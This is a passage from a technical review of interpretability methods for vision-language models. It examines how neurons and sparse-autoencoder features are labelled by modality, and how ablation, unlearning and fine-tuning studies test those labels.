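For each neuron, GPT-4o received eight worked examples and five of the neuron's strongest samples, and the researchers tested the explanation on five others. Given five photographs of indoor scenes without masks, GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to "indoor settings or rooms", but with masks over the images it correctly identified lamps. This step therefore needs the activations on individual tokens as well as the 141 MB list of strongest samples.

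Suppose explaining a neuron takes one request, testing it takes five, and each request has 10,000 input tokens. Covering the whole network would take 2.1 million requests and 21 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, that is about $21,000, or 6 cents per neuron. If each request takes ten seconds and 100 run at a time, the job would take two and a half days. Explaining and testing only the 3,523 neurons that pass a 1% screen would cost about $210.

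Generating more explanations doesn't make them more accurate. Using the samples that activate a neuron most strongly, instead of random ones, raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.149 to 0.240 for text neurons, but only from 0.140 to 0.160 for visual neurons. It makes sense to determine a neuron's label with cheaper tests before paying for an explanation.

### Larger models

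The next table shows how these totals grow for two larger text models, Qwen3-32B, with about 1.6 million neurons, and Chinchilla 70B, with about 2.6 million. It is based on the same 23,000 samples of 700 tokens for storage and 1,000 samples for ablation, and on the assumption that forward-pass time grows in proportion to model size.

| | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen3-32B | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
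| Every activation | 11 TB | 53 TB | 84 TB |
| Token activations for the 50 strongest samples | 25 GB | 115 GB | 184 GB |
| Ablating every neuron separately | 204 days | 12 years | 42 years |
| Input tokens for explaining every neuron | 21 billion | 98 billion | 157 billion |

Storage and the work of writing explanations both grow with the number of neurons. Ablation time grows faster, because a larger model has more neurons to test and each test takes longer. Storage also grows with image size, because larger images can produce more tokens. A model that turns a detailed photograph into 2,800 tokens instead of 700 needs four times the storage for each neuron's activations.

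Many recent large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of the many feed-forward blocks in a layer. A neuron in a rarely used block processes few tokens, so getting a stable score for it requires a larger probing set. Wang and colleagues restricted their main analysis to 7B models that are not mixtures of experts so that they could scan every layer and neuron. It is still unclear whether their findings hold for models with 70B or more parameters.

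## Testing whether the labels hold

If a group of neurons is correctly labeled "visual", removing it should make the model worse at tasks that depend on images and leave it about as good at tasks in text alone. The same neurons should also be labeled visual when the search is repeated with other images or a slightly different score. Some of the most thorough tests of this kind come from research on text models, and their designs can also be used to test modality labels.

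### The ablation grid

An ablation grid has a row for each group of neurons and a column for each kind of task. The researcher removes the visual, text and multimodal neurons in separate runs, along with a random group for each, and measures the model on both kinds of task every time. Here is an invented grid for a model that answers 65% of four-option questions about images correctly and 70% of those in text:

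| Neurons removed | Fall on image questions (points) | Fall on text questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 visual | 22 | 4 |
| 5,000 random, matched to the visual ones | 4 | 3 |
| 5,000 text | 13 | 26 |
| 5,000 random, matched to the text ones | 5 | 5 |
| 5,000 multimodal | 17 | 15 |
| 5,000 random, matched to the multimodal ones | 4 | 4 |
| All 15,000 labelled neurons | 38 | 41 |

The results support the visual label. Removing the visual neurons lowers the score on image questions by 18 points more than removing the matched random neurons does, but lowers the score on text questions by only 1 point more. Removing the text neurons lowers both scores, which doesn't count against their label because image questions also contain text. Removing the multimodal neurons lowers both scores by similar amounts, but so would removing any group of neurons the model needs for every task, such as those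 that keep its sentences grammatical. The grid is therefore a stricter test of the visual label than of the multimodal one.

Removing all 15,000 neurons together leaves the model close to 25% on both tasks, the score for guessing. Removing any sufficiently important group would do the same, whether or not its neurons prefer a modality, so this row shows that the neurons are important but not that they are modality-specific. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test in MINER by silencing the neurons of every modality at once.

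The random groups need matching because many scores select strongly active neurons, while an ordinary random sample contains many weakly active ones whose removal does little. For each labelled neuron, the researcher can draw another from the same layer with a similar root mean square activation. The layer matters because a neuron in an earlier layer can affect more later layers. Repeating the draw 20 times shows how much the damage varies by chance. If removing the labelled group does more damage than removing any of the 20 random groups, the p-value is 1/21, or about 5%.

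Answering the image questions must also require seeing the image. A model can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing it, and removing visual neurons would not change that answer. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, excludes questions that models can answer from the text alone. Researchers can filter other benchmarks similarly by keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong when given a blank image.

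### A full grid from text models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the August 2026 study that compared neuron overlap between tasks, also contains a much larger ablation grid. It covers 46 text tasks from four domains, run on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is". The researchers used attribution patching to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

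They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task. With 46 tasks, that makes 2,070 combinations. They left out the combinations in which a task's neurons would face the same task again, because damage there would be no surprise. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. The averages for each domain's neurons were:

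| Domain | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks in the domain (points) | Fall on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074).

**Four cut-offs.** The researchers repeated the ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with four different numbers of neurons:

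| Share of neurons replaced | Fall within the domain (points) | Fall in other domains (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The neurons are specific at every cut-off, but as the selection widens, the ratio of damage on target tasks to damage on unrelated tasks shrinks by a factor of five. The gap between the two grows from 13.8 to 26.4 points, so a study that reported only the gap would make the widest selection look best. At 5%, disabling the "specialised" neurons also lowers scores on unrelated tasks by more than 16 points. A good deal of this general damage already occurs in the range that includes MINER's 2% and the 1% used in several other searches, at least in Qwen2.5-32B.

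Elsewhere, the same study gives the fall within domains for Qwen2.5-32B at 0.1% as 24.0 points instead of 18.3. The lower figure matches a plain average over the four domains, and the higher one probably averages over pairs of tasks, which gives the 20 formal reasoning tasks more weight. Results from a modality grid with ten image benchmarks and two text benchmarks would also depend on how the average is taken.

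The researchers also tested whether the groups of neurons merely reflected the wording of the tasks. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains well, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the similarity of their input vectors scored only 0.04. The same kind of check would be harder to pass for modalities, because image and text tokens are already easy to tell apart when they enter the language backbone. A neuron search that separates the two may have found only that initial difference, which is another reason to look at the effects on tasks.

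### What to put in place of the activation

Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but the neuron may never take that value. If its activations run from 3 to 5, setting it to zero shifts every later layer by an unusual amount, and the damage may come from that shift. Replacing each activation with the mean, say 4, removes only the variation between inputs. Resampling uses the neuron's activation on a different input, so the replacement is a value the neuron does produce.

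*Modular Cognitive Architecture* compares all three in Qwen2.5-32B. The resampled values came from the other problem in each pair. Each cell gives the fall in accuracy within the domain, followed by the fall in other domains:

| Domain | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
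| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The same effect is larger under all three methods, but its size varies greatly. Replacing the activations of the physical reasoning neurons lowers the score by 14.9 points or 1.8, depending on the replacement. Resampling did the most damage because the other problem has a different answer, so its activations push the model towards a wrong one, whereas the mean only removes information. Comparing a visual group that one study resampled with a text group that another study set to zero would therefore be meaningless.

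For a visual neuron, the replacement value can come from another photograph. LLaVA 1.5 always produces 576 image tokens, so every position has a counterpart. Two text inputs should have the same number of tokens, as in the 46-task study. Moving a neuron's value from a text token to an image token would again create an unnatural input.

The choice of replacement value matters most for enormous activations like those in LLaMA2-7B, which the model needs only as constants. Replacing them only with zero would have made them seem to carry far more information than they do.

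### Five neurons that stop LLaVA from writing

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, show how easily ablation can mislead a search for visual neurons. They ranked units in LLaVA 1.5 7B and InstructBLIP 7B with the score

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}\right|^{\alpha}|a_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, $M$ is the number of images, and the gradient measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that activation. For InstructBLIP they set $\alpha$ to 1, which uses both parts. For LLaVA they set it to 0, which leaves only the average size of the activation.

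The images came from ten ImageNet categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains, with 300 per category for ranking and another 100 for testing. The prompt was always "Describe the object in this image". The team masked units in order of rank and tracked CLIPScore, which measures how well the description matches the picture, and perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to the model (lower is better). They defined complete collapse as perplexity rising at least tenfold in one step with CLIPScore at 22 or lower.

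| Where the team masked units | LLaVA 1.5 7B | InstructBLIP 7B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons in the language model | 5 | 1,200 to 10,600 | Complete collapse |
| Output positions of feed-forward blocks | 4 | 1,000 to 14,400 | Complete collapse |
| Connector | 2,500 to 4,000 of 4,096 | 30 to 150 of 9,216 | Descriptions stop matching the image |
| Image encoder | 17,500 to 30,000 of 98,304 | 20,000 to 62,500 of 239,616 | Descriptions stop matching the image |

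The often-repeated figure of four neurons refers to output positions, which are places in the vector that a feed-forward block adds to a token. If neurons are counted as hidden-layer units, there are five. Three are in layer 1 of LLaVA's language model and two are in layer 30, counting from zero. All ten categories had the same five. Masking them raised perplexity from between 2 and 3 to between 7,000 and 10,000, and the model then wrote nothing or repeated characters.

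The top five neurons are not visual in any useful sense, because masking them also made the model collapse when the input was pure text. The text column of the grid is the only evidence of this. The image results alone would fit a discovery of visual neurons. The ranking came from image prompts, masking the top five neurons destroyed the model's descriptions, masking five random neurons had a negligible effect, and the selection didn't change from one category to the next.

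The random control was also too easy to beat. Lu and colleagues drew it from neurons they had not identified as critical, and five such neurons out of 352,256 will almost never be unusual. Neurons matched for activation size would have made a fairer comparison, though layer 1 may have hardly any others as active as those three. If so, the researcher should set such outliers aside before comparing the other groups.

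CLIPScore alone doesn't reliably show what masking has damaged. Masking LLaVA's first four neurons lowered CLIPScore on car images from 31 to 21 while perplexity hardly changed. Masking much of the connector or the image encoder also gave a low CLIPScore and fairly stable perplexity. With the four neurons masked, the text had begun to break down, with stray fragments such as "archivi". With the connector or image encoder masked, the sentences were fluent but no longer described the picture. Testing the model on text questions or reading its output distinguishes the two kinds of damage.

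These neurons may be connected with the very large activations that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, which belongs to the model family that LLaVA 1.5's backbone comes from. Those activations occur at two fixed positions in the token vectors. Of the four output positions in LLaVA, two are in an early layer and two are near the end. If the neurons and the large activations are connected, replacing the five neurons' activations with their average at each token position should do much less damage than masking the neurons.

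InstructBLIP was more robust, but it still collapsed after losing only 0.3% to 3% of the neurons in its language model. Researchers who remove 1% or 2% of a model's neurons are within that range. Lu and colleagues tested only 7B models, and their method finds a set of neurons whose removal is enough to cause collapse, though a smaller set might also be enough.

### Units that text and vision-language models share

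Collapse also complicates the best-known evidence that text models and vision-language models use the same neurons. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui et al.) compared vision-language models with text models trained for mathematics or reasoning. The text models solved word problems, and the vision-language models solved geometry problems with diagrams. Each input included the model's own written solution. A neuron counted as activated if removing it changed its layer's output by more than a set amount on every input.

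More than two thirds of the units activated in either model were activated in both, in four of the five pairs:

| Vision-language model | Text model | Shared units | Share of all activated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3 8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3 8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| InternVL 2.5 4B | Qwen2.5 3B, tuned for maths | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5 3B, tuned for maths | 2,645 | 68.3% |
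| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3 8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

Cui and colleagues describe the last pair as having different backbones, although their own list of models gives an 8B Llama 3 for both.

Cui and colleagues counted rows and columns of the attention matrices as units, along with feed-forward neurons. The shared units were concentrated in the matrix that produces attention keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attract attention, and only a small minority were feed-forward neurons. The finding therefore applies more to attention than to the neurons that most modality searches examine.

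Some overlap is also inevitable because, when a vision-language model and a text model descend from the same base model, most of their weights start out identical. The rule that a unit must matter on every input also favours units that the model needs for any text, and both models processed a lot of text because each geometry problem came with a written solution. A comparison between two unrelated tasks in one model, such as arithmetic and news articles, is missing. If 70% of the units were shared there too, the overlap would have little to do with reasoning or modality.

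To test the shared units, Cui and colleagues set the weights that feed or read them to zero. Every score in three vision-language models fell to exactly 0. Removing equally many random units from the same layers and modules did much less damage:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: intact | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: random units removed | InternVL 2.5 4B: intact | InternVL 2.5 4B: random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
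| MathVista (maths with images) | 37.5 | 32.6 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 54.5 | 45.6 | 97.4 | 63.4 |
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | 86.2 | 75.9 | 90.8 | 82.2 |

They concluded that the shared units are both necessary for multi-step inference and specific to it. The zero scores support the first claim but are evidence against the second. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains an object, so a model that always answered "yes" would still be right about half the time. A score of 0 means the model no longer gave usable answers. POPE also needs very little multi-step inference, so disabling units specific to inference should have left the score mostly intact. The result looks like a larger version of the collapse that Lu and colleagues found.

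It would be more informative to remove the shared units in steps, as in the sweep from 0.05% to 5%, and see whether maths scores fall before POPE scores do.

### When removing a neuron changes nothing

A neuron can matter even if removing it has no effect, because later layers can make up for the loss. Suppose neuron F adds 1.6 to the score of "doughnut", as in the earlier example. A neuron J in a later layer could add 1.2 to the same word, but only when the vector from F is absent, so J is normally off. Removing F switches J on, and the score drops by 0.4 instead of 1.6. Removing J alone changes nothing, because it was already off. The score drops by the full 1.6 only when both are removed.

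Rescaling the final vector has a similar effect, even without a backup neuron. For example, suppose the vector is (3, 4), the first number counts towards "doughnut", and rescaling divides by the vector's length, 5. The "doughnut" score is 3/5 = 0.6. If we remove a neuron that supplied 1 of the 3, the vector becomes (2, 4), its length falls to 4.47, and the score is 2/4.47 = 0.45. If the length had stayed at 5, the score would have been 0.4, so rescaling hides about a quarter of the loss.

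To measure compensation, the researcher can remove F while holding every later neuron and attention step at its value from the ordinary run. The fall in the word's score is then F's direct effect, which is 1.6 in the example with neuron J. When later layers are free to respond, the score falls by only 0.4, so they made up 1.2. A study should state whether it reports the direct effect or the fall that remains after later layers respond.

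Lu and colleagues suggest something similar for whole groups of neurons. They attribute the sudden collapse to errors building up beyond what the network can correct, which implies that it can correct smaller errors. They didn't test this explanation, but InstructBLIP did lose at least a thousand of its top-ranked neurons before collapsing.

Small benchmarks also make effects hard to detect. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a real loss of 2 points can easily go unnoticed. When Huo and colleagues silenced their domain neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and accuracy barely moved, the neurons may have been unimportant, or other parts of the model may have compensated. Removing larger groups of neurons and measuring the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy make a null result more convincing.

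### Agreement between repeated searches

The grid tests one set of labels, and a different sample of images might have produced another. Labelling the neurons twice can test for this, but the percentage of labels that agree overstates consistency when a label is rare. If two searches each labelled 5% of neurons visual at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of neurons, mostly because both would leave the same ones unlabelled.

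Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two searches of 1,000 neurons each find 50 visual ones, 30 of them the same. They agree on those 30 and on the 930 that neither selected, so $p_o$ is 0.96. With $p_e$ = 0.905, kappa is 0.58. That is far from chance, but 20 of every 50 visual neurons would lose their label in the second search.

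Each repeat should change one thing at a time. A new random sample from the same set of photographs shows sampling error, and a new dataset also shows how far the labels depend on what the images contain. MINER was very sensitive to the dataset, since the damage from disabling its selected neurons varied widely between combinations of the same four datasets. Training also introduces variation. To test this, a researcher can train several connectors from different random starting points on one frozen language model and check whether the same neurons become visual each time. Because the language model stays the same, the labels can be compared neuron by neuron.

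Neurons can't be matched between models with different backbones, so only the overall pattern can be compared. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* ranked pairs of tasks by neuron overlap in each of six models and correlated the rankings between models. The average correlation was 0.70, where 1 means identical order. For the damage from ablation, it was 0.59. The equivalent test for modalities would compare the ablation grids of several models.

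Scores that measure different properties need not agree. A neuron that responds strongly to images but contributes nothing to the answer should pass a search based on response and fail one based on contribution. Disagreement between two measures of response, such as the mean and the root mean square, is more worrying.

Stability also doesn't prove that a label is right. In LLaVA, the same five neurons appeared across ten categories of image, but labeling them "visual" would still have been wrong.

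### Why studies place the neurons in different layers

The main studies disagree about where modality-specific and multimodal neurons lie:

| Study | Model | What the score measures | Where the neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio | Activation size on each modality's tokens | Mostly early layers, with a small group in the last ones |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Strong activations on both image and text tokens | Multimodal examples in layers 21, 29 and 31 |
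| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA and Qwen-VL | Direct contribution to the answer | Mostly deep layers for text, image and both together |
| Fu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Direct contribution to the answer | Deeper layers for text, shallower ones for image and both together |

Differences in definition could produce much of this. MINER's raw scores favour layers with larger activations. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and selected neurons in layers 1 and 30, which resembles MINER's pattern of early layers plus a small group at the end. MINER's pattern may therefore only reflect where activations are largest. Comparing each neuron's image score with its own text score, and counting the selective neurons in each layer, would remove the effect of activation size.

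Xu and colleagues measure neuron activations on text tokens that share an input with an image. Attention copies image content into those tokens, which could make a visual neuron in a late layer look multimodal. Running the captions without the images would show whether the late-layer neurons labeled multimodal keep that label.

The direct contribution score favours the last layers, so we would expect it to select deep neurons in LLaVA and Qwen-VL whether or not they are modality-specific. That bias doesn't explain InstructBLIP's shallow image neurons as easily. Fu and colleagues attribute them to InstructBLIP's image compression, but a few early neurons with extreme activations at the last token could also produce the pattern.

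None of the three definitions is wrong, but their layer patterns describe different things. Applying all three to one model with the same probing set would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Unlearning

A label is useful if acting on it works better than ignoring it. Unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget selected facts, is a good test because a fact removed from one modality often remains available in the other. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MANU for this problem.

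MANU runs the model on a set of facts to forget and a set of facts to keep, presenting each set once as text alone and once as text with an image. It gives every neuron four scores for each set. The first is the size of the selectivity index, which here compares the neuron's average absolute activation on inputs with an image to its average on text alone. Two others make the same kind of comparison for how often the neuron is strongly active and for its squared activations. The fourth measures how much the neuron's activations vary. MANU sums the four scores for each set, divides the forget total by the keep total, and prunes the neurons with the highest ratios.

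For example, a neuron might average 2.0 with images and 0.5 without them on the facts to forget, which gives a selectivity of 0.6. On the facts to keep, it averages 1.0 and 0.8, which gives a selectivity of 0.11. The ratio of the two is 5.4, so by this score alone the neuron is a candidate for pruning. Another neuron might average 2.0 on the facts to forget both with and without images. Its selectivity is zero, although it responds strongly to the facts in either form and would seem the better one to remove. Only the variation score can rank such a neuron at the top. That score also has no upper limit, while the other three cannot exceed 1, so it may decide many of the rankings.

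Liu and colleagues tested MANU by having LLaVA 1.5 7B and Idefics2 8B forget 5%, 10% or 15% of a set of invented personal profiles. They compared it with five methods that ignore modality. Four retrain the model, for instance by reversing its training on the facts to forget, and the fifth only adds an instruction not to reveal private information. Two of the retraining methods removed the facts well when the question came with an image but poorly when it was text alone, and the other two showed a similar imbalance. MANU reduced accuracy on both kinds of question by similar amounts, and it was the best or second-best method across the tests. Reversing the training sometimes removed more, as with LLaVA at 15%, but did far more damage to the model's knowledge of the profiles it should have kept.

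This gives some support to the idea that forgetting needs attention to both modalities. It supports the neuron scores less, because none of the five alternatives prunes neurons, so the gain may come from pruning itself rather than from the scores. Pruning an equal number of neurons with the text and image inputs pooled into one set would separate the two explanations.

### Fine-tuning

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) use neuron labels to train models that translate the text in images, such as signs or menus. Their method, *MNAFT*, finds neurons in both the vision and language parts of the model, classifies them as specific to one language or shared by all languages, and estimates how much each matters for a given translation task. It then fine-tunes only the relevant neurons in selected layers. The team report that MNAFT clearly outperforms ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, methods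 that train only a small number of parameters, and systems that chain separate models together.

Despite the word "modality" in the method's full name, the labels mainly concern languages. The gain over full fine-tuning suggests that updating fewer neurons protects what the model already knew. Showing that the labels also contribute to the gain would require a comparison with fine-tuning an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

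Jin and colleagues ran a control of that kind for NeuPAT when they assigned neurons to groups at random, which removed much of the benefit. They also compared NeuPAT with several methods that don't sort neurons by modality, using Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Average on 11 text benchmarks | Average on 5 image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 48.99 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary training | 43.92 | 60.98 |
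| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 45.82 | 58.07 |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important weights | 46.27 | 57.51 |
| TIES, which merges the trained model with the original | 45.07 | 60.91 |
| WINGS, which changes the model's architecture | 46.22 | 62.17 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |

EWC is the most informative comparison because, like NeuPAT, it protects the parts of the model that matter for its existing abilities, but it doesn't distinguish text from images. It kept less of the model's skill with text than NeuPAT did and performed worse on images. WINGS had the best image results but required a new architecture.

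NeuPAT's average text score hides uneven results. It scored 56.4 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, better than the 50.4 from ordinary training but well below the original model's 64.6. A gain from 47.8 to 53.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, made up for much of that loss in the average. Protecting the neurons that responded most to text therefore didn't preserve all of the model's text skills.

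## Searching learned features instead of single neurons

Every method so far labels one neuron at a time, which works best if each neuron responds to one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic and respond to several. Such a neuron might respond to dogs in pictures and to the word "tax" in text. It would pass a loose test for multimodality because it is active on both image and text tokens, even though the two concepts are unrelated. Correlating its activations across image-caption pairs would probably reveal the mismatch, but not what the network represents instead.

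### Two neurons that share two features

One explanation is that the network stores a concept as a feature, a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, K and L, and two features. Only image tokens activate the dog feature, which adds 2 to K and 1 to L for each unit of its strength. Only text tokens activate the tax feature, which adds 1 to K and 2 to L.

| Token | Dog feature | Tax feature | Neuron K | Neuron L |
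|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch showing a dog | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| The word "tax" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The features are perfectly modality-specific, but a researcher might well call the neurons multimodal, because both are active on both tokens, with selectivity indices of 0.33 and −0.33. Simple arithmetic recovers the features. The dog feature's strength is (2K − L)/3 and the tax feature's is (2L − K)/3, which gives 3 and 0 for the image patch.

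Ablating K would not correct the mistake, because it disrupts both modalities, as it would if K were truly multimodal. Setting K to zero on the dog patch leaves L at 3, so the dog feature is −1 and the tax feature is 2. On the word "tax", the values become −2 and 4, respectively.

The arithmetic works because the layer has as many neurons as features. Many researchers think networks store far more features than they have neurons. Suppose a third feature adds 1 to each neuron. If K and L are both at 3, the third feature could be active at a strength of 3, or the dog and tax features could each be active at a strength of 1. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption, such as that only a few features are active at once, which favours the third feature.

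### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds this assumption into its training. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, usually the token vectors that pass from one layer to the next. For a token vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the vector into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up these directions, weighted by the activations, plus a constant vector $b$. Training minimises

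$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If every feature direction in the example has length 1, the third feature can reconstruct the two neurons' values with an activation of 4.24, whereas the dog and tax features need activations totalling 4.47. Both reconstructions are exact, so the single feature gives a lower loss because its penalty is smaller.

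The penalty also pushes every activation below the value that would reconstruct the token best. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each token. Some features, called dead features, then never reach the top $k$ and stop learning. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) describes a common remedy, an extra loss that makes inactive features help to reconstruct the token.

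### Labelling a feature by modality

The scores for neurons also work for features. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, use the share of a feature's activation that comes from images:

$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{image}}}{\bar{z}_{\text{image}}+\bar{z}_{\text{text}}}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the feature's average activation on inputs of one modality. A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, 0 means only text does, and 0.5 means both do equally. For example, averages of 0.6 on images and 0.2 on text give a score of 0.75. The score equals $(1+S)/2$, where $S$ is the selectivity index, and it always lies between 0 and 1 because SAE activations cannot be negative.

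A score near 0.5 shows only that a feature is multimodal in the loose sense, because features, like neurons, can be polysemantic. Liao and colleagues found one in Qwen2.5-VL 7B that responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". To check whether a feature represents the same concept in images and text, they collected the images and captions that activated it most and hid the parts where it was inactive. Qwen3-VL 8B described what remained of each image. A 30B language model then summarised the image descriptions and the text samples separately and judged whether the two summaries agreed.

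In the four layers tested, 66% to 77% of an ordinary SAE's features had a summary in both modalities. The summaries matched for only 29% to 33% of those, so 20% to 25% of the features with any summary were multimodal in the strict sense.

Liao and colleagues also trained an SAE with extra penalties that encourage each feature to cover one coherent region of an image. Among multimodal features, those with summaries in both modalities, the share whose summaries matched rose by 1 to 4 percentage points in every layer. But fewer features were multimodal, so the share of all features that were multimodal and had matching summaries fell in three of the four layers, for example from 25% to 18% in layer 10.

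The way a feature is explained can change its label. When a vision-language model summarised the masked images directly, without first describing each one, the share of layer 5 features with any summary fell from 98.8% to 66.4%. One feature responds to Big Ben in both pictures and text. The two-step method described its images as a tall, ornate clock tower, but the direct method found nothing in common between them, so it would have made the feature look like a text feature.

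### Multimodal concepts in LLaVA-NeXT

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, classified features as visual, textual or multimodal. They used an existing SAE for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 8B, with 131,072 features and a $k$ of 256, and examined the first 5,000 features. The inputs came from the first 15% of LLaVA-NeXT's dataset, in which each sample is an image with a question and an answer.

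For each feature and sample, the team averaged the activation over the image tokens and, separately, over the text tokens. They kept the five samples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average. LLaVA-72B, a larger vision-language model, then proposed up to two concepts for the feature:

- **Visual hypothesis.** LLaVA-72B received the five images, with every patch that did not activate the feature blacked out, and the question and answer for each.
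- **Textual hypothesis.** LLaVA-72B received the five texts, with the activating tokens marked, and the complete image for each.

It could also answer that the samples had no concept in common. The team then evaluated the hypotheses with CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. If a feature had both hypotheses, the team compared the two phrases using each model's text encoder. The feature counted as multimodal if the cosine similarity was above 0.8 in both models. Otherwise it received the label of whichever hypothesis matched its own samples better.

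| Label | Features | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | 2,291 | 45.8% |
| Visual | 470 | 9.4% |
| Multimodal | 132 | 2.6% |
| No label | 2,107 | 42.1% |

Only 249 features had both a visual and a textual hypothesis, and the number counted as multimodal depends heavily on the similarity threshold, falling from 223 at 0.70 to 23 at 0.90. The 117 features that scored below 0.8 were labeled "visual" or "textual", although LLaVA-72B had proposed a concept for each in both modalities. Some of them may be polysemantic, like the feature for pugs and "umpire".

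The team repeated the analysis on part of COCO for the first 1,000 features. The textual count fell from 639 to 537, the visual count from 85 to 57 and the multimodal count from 19 to 9. The table meant to show the similarity between the two sets of concepts instead repeats some of these counts, so the agreement for individual features is unknown.

The evaluation also tested whether each visual hypothesis described the images it came from, by ranking it against the other hypotheses. The correct one ranked first 45% of the time with CLIP as the judge and 47% with ALIGN, compared with 15% and 13% for an earlier method that showed the explainer only masked images. Part of the gain may come from ranking against fewer hypotheses, because the earlier method produced 1,391 visual hypotheses and the new one about 600. When the test instead compared the images with broad categories such as "object"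 or "texture", the two methods scored nearly the same (22.0 and 20.8 with CLIP, 16.7 for both with ALIGN).

**Scoring with aligned models.** CLIP and ALIGN learned from images and their captions, so they can give similar vectors to different concepts that often appear together. A feature that responds to pictures of surfboards and to the word "ocean" might therefore pass as multimodal. CLIP is also not an independent check here, because LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder is itself a CLIP model and may have learned the same associations. A useful control would pair one feature's visual hypothesis with another feature's textual hypothesis. If many of these mismatched pairs also score above 0.8, the threshold is too low.

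The hypotheses were also not independent, because LLaVA-72B received the question and answer when it generated the visual concept, and the image when it generated the textual one. Its instructions were to concentrate on one modality, but a picture of a kayak could still influence how it described a few marked words. Generating each hypothesis again without the other modality would show how many of the 132 matches remain.

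Lanza and colleagues also fixed one feature of each type at an activation of 60, about 20 times the average, and asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, but they tested only one feature of each type, so the result is only an illustration, and they do not claim a causal relationship.

The shares look very different in Qwen2.5-VL, where Liao and colleagues found more visual features than textual ones in every layer. Text-only features made up 5% to 7% of those with a summary, whereas 79% of the labelled features in LLaVA-NeXT were textual. The two studies used different models, layers and texts, with short captions in one and questions with long answers in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from 2026, likewise warns that the accuracy and retrieval results of multimodal SAE applications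 depend on the modality and the protocol.

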